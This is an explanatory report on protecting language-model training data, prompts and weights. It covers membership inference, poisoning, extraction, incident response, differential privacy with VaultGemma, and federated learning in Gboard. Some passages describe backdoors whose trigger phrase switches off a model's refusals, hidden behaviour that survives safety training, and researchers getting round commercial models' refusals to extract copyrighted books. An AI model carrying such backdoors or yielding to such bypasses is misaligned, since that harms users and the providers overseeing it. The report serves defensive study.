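# Protecting the data and weights of large language models, and responding when they are poisoned, copied or breached

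## What can be stolen or corrupted in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes the probability of each possible next token (a fragment of text), picks one, appends it and repeats. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. The weights are an ordinary but very large file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without asking its owner. Running a trained model on a prompt to get an answer is called inference.

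Attackers can steal a language model's training data, its users' prompts or its weights. The training text may contain home addresses and medical details, and users' prompts include things they would not put in an email. The weights cost a great deal of money to produce. Some attackers instead want to change how the model behaves, either for everybody or only when a certain phrase appears.

Most of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current final edition of its taxonomy. A draft successor with the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is open for comment until 18 December 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that call tools and act over several steps.

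### From the web page to the prompt

Suppose a company trains a model and rents out access to it, and a hospital uses the service to summarise patients' letters.

The company first collects text, mostly from the web, and gathers more than anyone could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make good use of the computing budget. The collected text includes private details and can include anything an attacker publishes. Some dataset makers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves. An attacker can buy a few of the domains on such a list and put new text there before the company downloads the pages.

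In pretraining, which comes next, the network predicts each next token in the collected text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This produces the finished weights and a series of intermediate copies, called checkpoints, which a thief could also run. The model can run without the training text but still contains some of it. Someone who types the opening of a memorised passage can sometimes get the rest, including phone numbers. Vassilev and colleagues report recovery rates above 8% for details such as email addresses in some models, though the models may also attach an address to the wrong person.

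A shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using much smaller sets of sample answers and human ratings. The hospital might add its own round on real letters. This would need care, because trainers often go over a small set several times, and Yuri Kramarz, an incident responder at Cisco, points out that a model memorises more of what it sees repeatedly. An attacker could also corrupt the model through the people who write and rate the sample answers, or through the starting model if the company took it from somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which hidden behaviour planted in a pretrained model survived later fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

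To host a model, the company copies its weights onto servers, often in another firm's data centre, and customers' programs reach the model through an interface (an API). At this stage, credentials protect nearly everything. A thief with a customer's key can send prompts at that customer's expense, and one with an administrator's key may get at the weights, the stored prompts or other customers' keys. Some developers publish their weights, so they don't have to keep them secret, but anyone can then alter the model and pass the altered version on.

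Finally the hospital sends a letter. Encryption can protect the letter in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the text sits readable in memory for a while and may be copied into a log. The hospital's application adds its own instructions and perhaps other documents from a database. This added material can leak without anybody breaking in. In one scenario described by Kramarz at Cisco, an employee asks about papers they have no right to see, and the model summarises them. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that user inputs may also go into future training data, which would put the letter back at the collection stage.

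### Leaking, poisoning and copying

What can go wrong along this path falls into three kinds of harm, and they call for different defences.

In a loss of confidentiality, someone learns what they should not: training text, weights, prompts, logs, keys. Vassilev and colleagues call this a privacy compromise. The crude form is a breach, in which an intruder without authority gets into a system and reaches the data. But some leaks need only ordinary questions to the model. Membership inference, for example, is an attack that establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. Training lowers the model's error on the examples it sees, so the attacker measures the error $L(x)$ on a record $x$ and guesses that $x$ was in the set if

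$$L(x) < \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the average error on training examples. For a hospital's model, a correct guess could reveal that a certain person was a patient. Stolen weights make this sort of probing easier, since the thief can try as often as they like with nobody watching. A theft of weights is therefore a possible leak of training data as well.

A loss of integrity changes what the model does, even if nothing is stolen. NIST defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage. The attacker may control part of the training data (data poisoning) or change the training process or the weights themselves (model poisoning). The result may be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase that switches off the model's refusals. The effect may also be narrower, such as wrong answers about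 one topic. Either way, the model can seem normal to anyone who never enters an input that reveals the problem.

A model can also be copied through permitted access. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy defines model extraction as an attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or its weights, and classifies it as a privacy attack. It is more useful to treat it separately, because the copier can be a paying customer who is allowed to query the model. So far, researchers have recovered only part of a model's weights this way. The taxonomy cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the internal width of commercial language models and one layer of their weights. It also cites a result of Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible, and that even rebuilding a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

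A commercial rival needs only a model that does the same jobs about as well, not one with the same weights or the same answer to every possible input. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. People commonly call this extraction too, although it falls outside the NIST glossary's strict definition because the copier learns nothing about the original's weights.

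Whether such copying counts as a security incident depends on the service's rules. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in US federal law. Under that definition, an incident is an occurrence that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, or one that violates law, security policies or acceptable use policies. If a provider's usage policy forbids distillation, a customer who does it anyway has therefore caused an incident, even without a breach.

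### Which protection works where

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people compute with data while limiting what anyone learns about the individuals or secrets in it. They mainly address leaks. Differential privacy caps how much one record can change the trained model. It doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction because, as Vassilev and colleagues write, it protects "the training data, not the model". Hardware methods such as secure enclaves can keep a hospital's letter from the people who operate the server, but they don't stop a poisoned model from running.

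Some protections interfere with others. For example, a protocol that hides each participant's contribution to training also hides malicious contributions, and a provider that cannot read prompts cannot search them for signs that someone is copying the model.

| Stage | Threat | Protection | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A central server gathers everyone's private text | Federated learning | The text stays on users' devices, which send only model updates |
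| Collection | The server infers private text from one user's update | Secure aggregation | The server sees the sum of many updates and no single one |
| Collection | An attacker swaps the content of a listed web page | Hash checks | The downloader compares each file with a fingerprint that the dataset's maker published |
| Collection | An attacker publishes poisoned text | Data filtering | The developer removes suspicious documents before training |
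| Pretraining, fine-tuning | The model memorises and repeats a record | Differential privacy | Clipping and noise during training limit the effect of any one record |
| Pretraining, hosting | A thief copies the weights | Encrypted storage, narrow access rights | Few accounts can read the file, and a stolen copy is useless without its key |
| Hosting | A thief uses a stolen credential | Key revocation and replacement | The old key stops working |
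| Inference | The server's operator reads prompts in memory | Secure enclave with remote attestation | Hardware isolates the memory and signs a statement of which software is running |
| Inference | The provider reads prompts | Homomorphic encryption | The server computes on the encrypted prompt without decrypting it |
| Training, inference | Several parties must pool inputs that they want to keep secret | Secure multiparty computation | They compute the result together without showing each other the inputs |
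| Logging | An intruder reads stored prompts | Zero data retention | The provider promises to store nothing after processing |
| Logging | Someone reads prompts unnoticed | Canary | The owner plants a unique secret and watches for its use |
| Public interface | A customer copies the model's abilities | Query limits and monitoring | The provider slows heavy users and looks for suspicious patterns |
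| After training | Unwanted data still shapes the weights | Machine unlearning | The developer retrains without the data, or adjusts the weights to cancel its effect |

The defenses in the table are not equally strong. Zero data retention is a promise that a customer usually has no technical means of checking. Hash checks catch a page that changed after the dataset's maker recorded it, but not one that was malicious from the start. Filtering has to catch those pages, and Vassilev and colleagues say that finding poisoned text in a large training corpus may be very difficult. They also say that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

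### Why ordinary incident response fits badly

Because protections fail, organisations also plan how to respond. The usual response cycle has six steps. A team prepares by listing its systems and deciding who may shut them down. It then detects the problem, contains the damage (by revoking a leaked key, for instance), removes the cause, restores service from a copy it trusts, and learns from what happened. NIST's 2012 guide drew the process as a circle, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues replaced that drawing because it dated from a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they want teams to share each lesson as soon as someone learns it.

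Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this applies to language models. Microsoft, in a post for security teams, says most of the fundamentals still hold, including putting one person in command, stopping the harm before the investigation is complete, and telling people plainly what is known. Kramarz, writing for Cisco, calls AI incidents a different category of problem. They disagree less than it seems, since Microsoft is mostly describing how to run a response, and Kramarz what a team can still delete, count or prove. The old methods work well enough for a plain break-in with a stolen password, but less well when the damage is in the model's weights or answers.

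A patient's record is harder to remove from a language model than from a database, where an administrator can delete it and check that it is gone. Training spreads the record's influence over a vast number of weights, none of which holds that record alone. Investigators also cannot extract a complete list of the personal data a model has memorised, so the size of the leak stays unknown. Stricter output filters are quick to add because they leave the memorised text in the model. Kramarz, at Cisco, estimates that they take days, while repeating the fine-tuning takes weeks and retraining from scratch takes months.

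Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, while approximate methods adjust the existing weights, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Kramarz therefore goes a little too far in writing that nobody can selectively remove memorised data without retraining the entire model. Nobody can list everything a model retains, but an investigator can get some evidence about particular people by running a membership test.

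Faults are also harder to reproduce in a language model than in ordinary software. In ordinary software, the same input usually triggers the same bug, so a responder can reproduce the failure, patch the code and run the input again to confirm the repair. A language model typically draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt may give a harmful answer today and a harmless one tomorrow. One clean test is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked, and Microsoft advises sustained monitoring instead. Investigators also need the exact answers the model gave at the time, so CoSAI calls for keeping raw outputs.

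This conflicts with the privacy protections. A provider that stores no prompts has no log for an intruder to steal, but also no record of what the intruder asked. Microsoft recommends settling that conflict before an incident. A hospital and its provider may well disagree about how to settle it.

Detection and containment are hardest when the attacker copies a model by querying it. The attack may involve no malware or forged login, only accounts sending questions that could each have come from an honest customer. The provider therefore has to examine the content of the queries and their similarity across accounts, not just their number. Once it is sure, it can close the accounts, but it cannot take back the answers already collected, and the attacker can keep training on them.

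## Training a model with differential privacy: VaultGemma

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the weights during training, because a memorised record is hard to remove afterwards. VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that Google released in September 2025, is the largest published attempt to train a language model this way from the first step. Google could not get it to reproduce its training text, but it is only about as capable as an ordinary model from 2020.

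### What attackers get out of ordinary models

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage in some form. An attacker extracts the passage by getting the model to write it out. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the two should be kept separate, because a model can hold text that no practical prompt brings out. The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and counts the passage as extracted only if the model produces the other 50 (about 37 words). Much shorter matches are poor evidence, since a good model can produce a common phrase without having seen the document.

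*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, with 5,000 from entries that appeared after its training ended. With ten-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it hadn't, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leakage was good guessing. With fifty-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so this model does memorise ordinary web text, but uncommonly.

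Models can memorise much of a famous book. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. By that standard, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. An attacker who could make 100,000 tries at each passage would reliably get only 12.3% of the book word for word, because the least likely passages in the count would take around $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries. This offers less protection if the weights have leaked, since a thief can compute the probability of a suspected passage directly instead of waiting for the model to generate it.

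Commercial services add safeguards against the extraction of memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four of these services the opening of a book, repeatedly asked for the continuation, and counted only long near-verbatim stretches. In their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but the researchers had to get round refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. The models date from 2025, so the results show that extracting nearly a whole book from a service with safeguards was possible, but not how common it is today.

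*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but this even more dramatic figure deserves less trust. According to Cooper, the measure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and the prompts contain detailed summaries that may give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine extraction.

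Popular novels exist in so many copies that they are a poor guide to what happens to one patient's phone number. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested a case closer to the hospital's. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set of more than 80,000 examples, repeating each between one and fifty times. They trained the models on the whole set three times, then prompted them with the words that came just before each detail. LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost nothing that appeared ten times or fewer, but 61.7% of the details that appeared fifty times. Details that appeared only once almost never leaked, but hospital letters repeat a patient's details all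 the time.

Membership inference is harder against large models than its prominence suggests. A stronger attack than the simple error threshold is to train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to test how well this attack can work. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. Under typical conditions, with one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the billion-weight model it was 0.553. Two passes over half as much data raised the AUC for one small model from 0.620 to 0.744, which suggests a greater risk in fine-tuning, where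 several passes are normal.

A membership score also reveals little about what will leak. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of membership inference and extraction, and Noor and colleagues found that one recent membership test was barely better than chance at predicting which planted details would leak (AUC 0.544). An investigator who runs such a test after weights are stolen would therefore get rather weak evidence, and a reassuring score would not prove that a patient's number is safe. This is one reason to want a limit that holds against every attack, including untried ones.

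### The definition, and what epsilon 2 means

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of a finished model. Call the procedure $\mathcal{A}$. It involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and any set $O$ of possible outcomes. In the standard form that McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use, the procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

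$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

In words, including a record can make any outcome at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely as it would have been without that record, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The same bound applies to leaving the record out, because the two datasets can be swapped. $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee.

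Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital's letter was in the training set, and then obtains the weights. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely these weights are with the letter than without it. Ignoring $\delta$, that factor is at most $e^{\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon = 2$ the limit is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so even odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of about 88%. An attacker who started at 0.1% would end below 1%.

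The 88% ceiling is a worst case over every attack and every possible record, and real attacks usually fall far short of it. The ceiling rises quickly with epsilon, to odds of 148 to 1 at $\epsilon = 5$ and nearly 3,000 to 1 at $\epsilon = 8$. With budgets that large, which are common in fine-tuning, most of the reassurance about privacy has to come from testing.

Delta covers rare outcomes for which the $e^{\epsilon}$ limit may fail. McKenna and colleagues say it is commonly set to around one divided by the number of records. That is rather loose on its own, since a scheme that published one random record in full could satisfy it. With the training method below, the guarantee weakens gradually in the unlikely cases instead of failing abruptly.

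The definition is also useful in practice because no computation on the output of a private procedure can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the training data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this property formally. After private training, people can query the weights any number of times, publish them or train another model on what they produce without weakening the guarantee.

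### DP-SGD, step by step

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how changing each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and change the weights a lot. DP-SGD, the private version, limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

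1. The software draws a batch at random, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit $C$, the software shrinks it to length $C$ and leaves its direction alone: $\mathrm{clip}(g_i) = g_i \cdot \min(1, C / \lVert g_i \rVert)$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
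5. It adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum. The standard deviation is $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides by the batch size, updates the weights and starts again.

In a toy example, the model has two weights, the limit is $C = 1$ and the batch contains two letters. One letter is unusual and has the gradient $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, so clipping divides it by five to give $(0.6, 0.8)$. The other letter's gradient is $(0.3, -0.4)$, with length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The clipped sum is $(0.9, 0.4)$. Without the unusual letter it would have been $(0.3, -0.4)$, and the distance between these two sums is exactly 1. No letter can shift the sum by more than that, whatever it contains. If the noise is $(0.5, -0.2)$, the result is $(1.4, 0.2)$, and anyone who sees it has difficulty telling which sum it came from.

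Here the noise is about as large as the signal, so a model trained this way would learn very little. With half a million letters in the batch, the signal could grow much larger while the noise stayed the same.

Each update can leak a little information about the training data, so the developer also has to track the total privacy loss. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the overall epsilon and delta from the noise multiplier, the number of steps and each example's chance of selection. In practice, developers set the privacy budget first and then calculate the smallest noise multiplier that meets it.

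DP-SGD takes a lot of computation, apart from any harm the noise does to the model. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD has to compute each example's gradient separately in order to clip it. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its TPUv6e chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, and the system ran 64 such rounds before each update of the weights.

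### Why the model is small and the batches are huge

Before training VaultGemma, Google's researchers wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model, larger batches and more steps. For ordinary models, researchers answer this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs that predict how well a larger run will go. McKenna and colleagues fitted scaling laws for training with differential privacy by training BERT models (which fill in missing words) of 4.5 million to 778 million weights under 18 noise levels.

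They found that what mattered most, besides the model's size and the number of steps, was the noise-batch ratio. This is the standard deviation of the noise after the software has divided by the batch size:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma C}{B}.$$

VaultGemma's published settings show how strong the effect is. Its noise multiplier was 0.614 and its expected batch size was 517,989 sequences, so the noise on each weight was only about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ of the clipping limit. The length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so with a billion weights it was about 0.04 of the limit. With a more ordinary batch of 1,024 and the same multiplier, it would have been about 19 times the limit, while the averaged gradient can never be longer than the limit. A smaller batch would have allowed a somewhat lower multiplier, but not one hundreds of times lower.

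The same arithmetic favours small models, because fewer weights mean a shorter noise vector. Smaller models also leave more computation for larger batches. Training takes roughly $6MBST$ arithmetic operations, for $M$ weights, batches of $B$ sequences, $S$ tokens per sequence and $T$ steps, so halving the number of weights allows batches twice as large with the same computation. McKenna and colleagues estimate that, with $10^{22}$ operations, the best private model has around $10^8$ weights, compared with about $10^{10}$ without privacy. Google also cut VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches.

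Extra computing eventually stops improving the model. With 100 million records and a privacy budget of $\epsilon = 1$, McKenna and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at around $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million weights. To improve the model further, a developer needs more people's data or a looser privacy guarantee. To train a billion-weight model optimally, they suggest using data from a billion people, $\epsilon \approx 10$ and about $10^{23}$ operations.

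### What Google built and what it gave up

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, used the training data of Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B, which is 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. They cut it into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with a final privacy budget of $\epsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. That is about 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 usually advised for a non-private model. After refitting the scaling laws for differentially private models, the team predicted the final training error to within 1%.

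The engineering worked, but VaultGemma is weak for the effort involved. The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | School science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
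| SIQA | Everyday social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA | Factual trivia | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the model as comparable in usefulness to a non-private model from about five years earlier. That seems fair, though VaultGemma scores clearly below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe.

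The trivia score is the most informative because DP-SGD treats a fact that appears in only a few sequences like a private detail, and suppresses both. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that the model then makes things up instead of admitting ignorance. They had several models write encyclopedia articles, split each article into single claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, even though OpenAI trained it before the Wikipedia articles in question existed. They suggest that noise spreads the model's probability over more candidate words, some of which are wrong.

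Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation using about a million samples from its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50, also accepting continuations that differed by up to 10%. They detected no memorised text, while every non-private Gemma model showed some. This is good evidence against casual leakage. But the test tried one prompt per passage and checked only the output, so it could not have found memorised passages that the model is very unlikely to produce, like those Cooper and colleagues detected in Llama by computing probabilities. VaultGemma relies on the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy to protect against leaking those.

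Nobody appears to have published a larger privately pretrained language model since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the Google software behind VaultGemma, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights at Google, but still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. The audits by Ramesh and colleagues and by Noor and colleagues, both from the second half of 2026, also use VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model. Google seems to have shifted its attention to fine-tuning, which Sinha (2026), one of VaultGemma's creators, covered in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

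### What the guarantee leaves out

The protection given by a budget of $\epsilon = 2$ depends on what counts as a record, which for VaultGemma is a single training sequence. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. This is why VaultGemma can answer trivia questions, but the training method does not distinguish between the name of a capital city and a home address that someone has posted on fifty websites.

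The formal guarantee weakens quickly as a person's information appears in more sequences. For $k$ sequences together, the limit on the odds is $e^{k\epsilon}$, again ignoring delta. This is $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, for two sequences and over a million to one for seven. A document can realistically reach seven, because Google's sampling included some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate unit. A long document also spans several sequences. Someone whose medical history fills a long forum thread therefore has much less formal protection than the per-sequence budget implies, even if nobody else repeated any of it.

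Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where the data is clearly linked to users, as it is with phone keyboards. Text from the open web mostly has no such link. The number of sequences also matters for poisoning, because the guarantee limits the influence of one malicious sequence much more tightly than that of a few hundred.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained the small GPT-2 model for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\epsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds can't apply directly to VaultGemma, which answers some trivia questions at $\epsilon = 2$ because its dataset and batches are very large.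 Still, the experiment suggests that differential privacy can, in practice, protect facts repeated many times, even where the formal guarantee is no longer useful.

### Cheaper ways to protect the training text

Few organisations could pretrain a model with differential privacy as Google did, and even fewer would want the resulting model. A hospital would more likely take a capable model trained without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the hospital's own letters. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to a code-completion model fine-tuned on private code.

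Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with planted contact details, this time using differentially private training at $\epsilon = 5$. They made 9,600 extraction attempts across four models, with three runs of each, and recovered none of the details, even those that appeared fifty times. Fifty copies at $\epsilon = 5$ amount to a formal privacy budget of 250, which is too large to guarantee anything, so this result applies only to the attacks they tried. Clipping without noise was not a reliable substitute. It delayed leakage in LLaMA, but at fifty repeats Gemma-3-1B leaked more with clipping (83.3%) than with no protection (61.7%).

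The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%, private fine-tuning lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 86.5% to 73.8% and LLaMA's from 78.8% to 47.4%. VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, no better than guessing. Private fine-tuning also makes it hard to teach a model new facts. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-J on Wikipedia articles about recent AI systems, 37.7% of its claims were correct without privacy and 31.6% at $\epsilon = 8$. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the private version had apparently learned nothing useful about those systems, though it kept what it knew from pretraining. Private fine-tuning is therefore better suited to teaching a hospital's model a format or style than medical details.

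Sinha and colleagues rightly object that private fine-tuning can give a false sense of security, because the base model may already have memorised personal details from the web and later training doesn't erase them. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the hospital, whose duty is to its patients, because their letters were presumably never on the web. VaultGemma's own privacy doesn't extend to data that a team adds by fine-tuning, and assuming that it does is at least as tempting a mistake. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without noise, it revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared fifty times.

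Developers can also remove personal details before training. Google filtered certain personal information and other sensitive data out of VaultGemma's training data. Redaction does little harm to the model's performance, and a filter that recognises a repeated phone number can delete every copy, which deals with a case that differential privacy can't protect. But redaction can miss details that identify someone indirectly. A letter without a name may still describe a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job, which together identify one person. Ramesh and colleagues cite several earlier studies and consider simple anonymisation insufficient for this reason among others. No redaction tool comes with a mathematical limit on what it has missed. Removing duplicate documents also helps, because it reduces the repetition that drives memorisation and brings the number of sequences that mention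 a person closer to one, as the guarantee assumes.

The remaining option is synthetic data. The hospital fine-tunes a model on the real letters with differential privacy, has it generate thousands of synthetic letters, and uses only those from then on. Nothing done to the synthetic letters can weaken the privacy guarantee, so other teams can train on them with ordinary methods and no further noise. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, DistilDP, in which a private "teacher" model writes the text and a smaller "student" model learns from it. In that paper's comparison, at $\epsilon = 2$, the teacher has 774 million weights and the student has 82 million.

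This is convenient, since the hospital has to add the noise only once and can keep the real letters locked away. But the guarantee covers the real letters, not the teacher's pretraining data, pieces of which could turn up in the invented text. The teacher's errors also carry over. Ramesh and colleagues chose their fine-tuning task to resemble this use, and their private models wrote fluent articles with more false statements than the non-private model's. Yet the private models often looked better by perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A hospital that judged its synthetic letters by perplexity could easily miss wrong doses in them.

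## Training on phones without collecting the text: Gboard

VaultGemma's training limits what the finished model can reveal, but Google still had to hold all the training text on its own servers. For years, Google avoided doing this with the text people type on their phones. Its Android keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. Google has trained these models by federated learning, in which the text stays on each phone and the phone sends back only changes to the model. In 2026 Google described a new system that instead uploads the text in encrypted form, because training on phones was slow and excluded many of them.

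### One round of training

The models are tiny by current standards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe networks of 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Google first pretrains each one on public web text. Training on phones then runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to phones that are charging and on an unmetered network. A timer stops a phone from taking part again for two to six days.
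2. Each phone briefly trains the model on its owner's text.
3. The phone subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended with. The difference, $\Delta_i$, is its update, which the phone clips to a fixed maximum length.
4. The server waits for at least 6,500 updates, averages them, adds random noise and changes the shared model.

Leaving out some refinements, a round with $m$ phones changes the shared weights $w$ to

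$$w' = w + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i + z\right),$$

where $z$ is the noise. The clipping and noise provide differential privacy, as they did for VaultGemma, but here they limit the effect of a whole phone instead of a single passage.

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee gets much of its strength from drawing examples at random. Google can't draw phones at random because they are available only while charging. Xu and colleagues therefore used a related method, DP-FTRL, which coordinates the noise across rounds. Its guarantee depends on how often any one phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, so the timer is very important.

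### What an update gives away

An update can reveal text even though the text never leaves the phone. A language model stores a row of numbers for each word it can take as input, and training changes only the rows for words that occur in the text. Gboard's models keep these rows separate from the ones they use to predict words, so a phone's raw update shows which words its owner typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model with high accuracy, and could also reconstruct their order. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent the attack.

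Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server sums the updates.

Suppose three phones have one-number updates of 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. Phones 1 and 2 share the mask 40, phones 1 and 3 share 15, and phones 2 and 3 share 70.

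| Phone | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 40 + 15 | 58 |
| 2 | 5 | − 40 + 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 2 | − 15 − 70 | 17 (−83, wrapped around) |

The server's total is 110, which wraps around to 10, the correct sum of 3, 5 and 2. The 58 from phone 1 gives the server no information about that phone's number, because the random masks made every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. A real update has millions of numbers, and the phones generate a mask for each from a short shared secret.

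Phones may also lose their connection. If phone 3 does so before sending anything, the server has 58 + 35 = 93 and needs to remove the leftover masks, 15 and 70, to get 8. To prepare for this, each phone splits its secrets into shares and gives them to the others, so that the remaining phones can rebuild the missing masks together. But if phone 3 is only late and its 17 then arrives, the server can remove the same masks and read its update. As *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains, each phone therefore adds a second, private mask. The other phones help the server remove either a phone's private mask or its shared ones, but never both.

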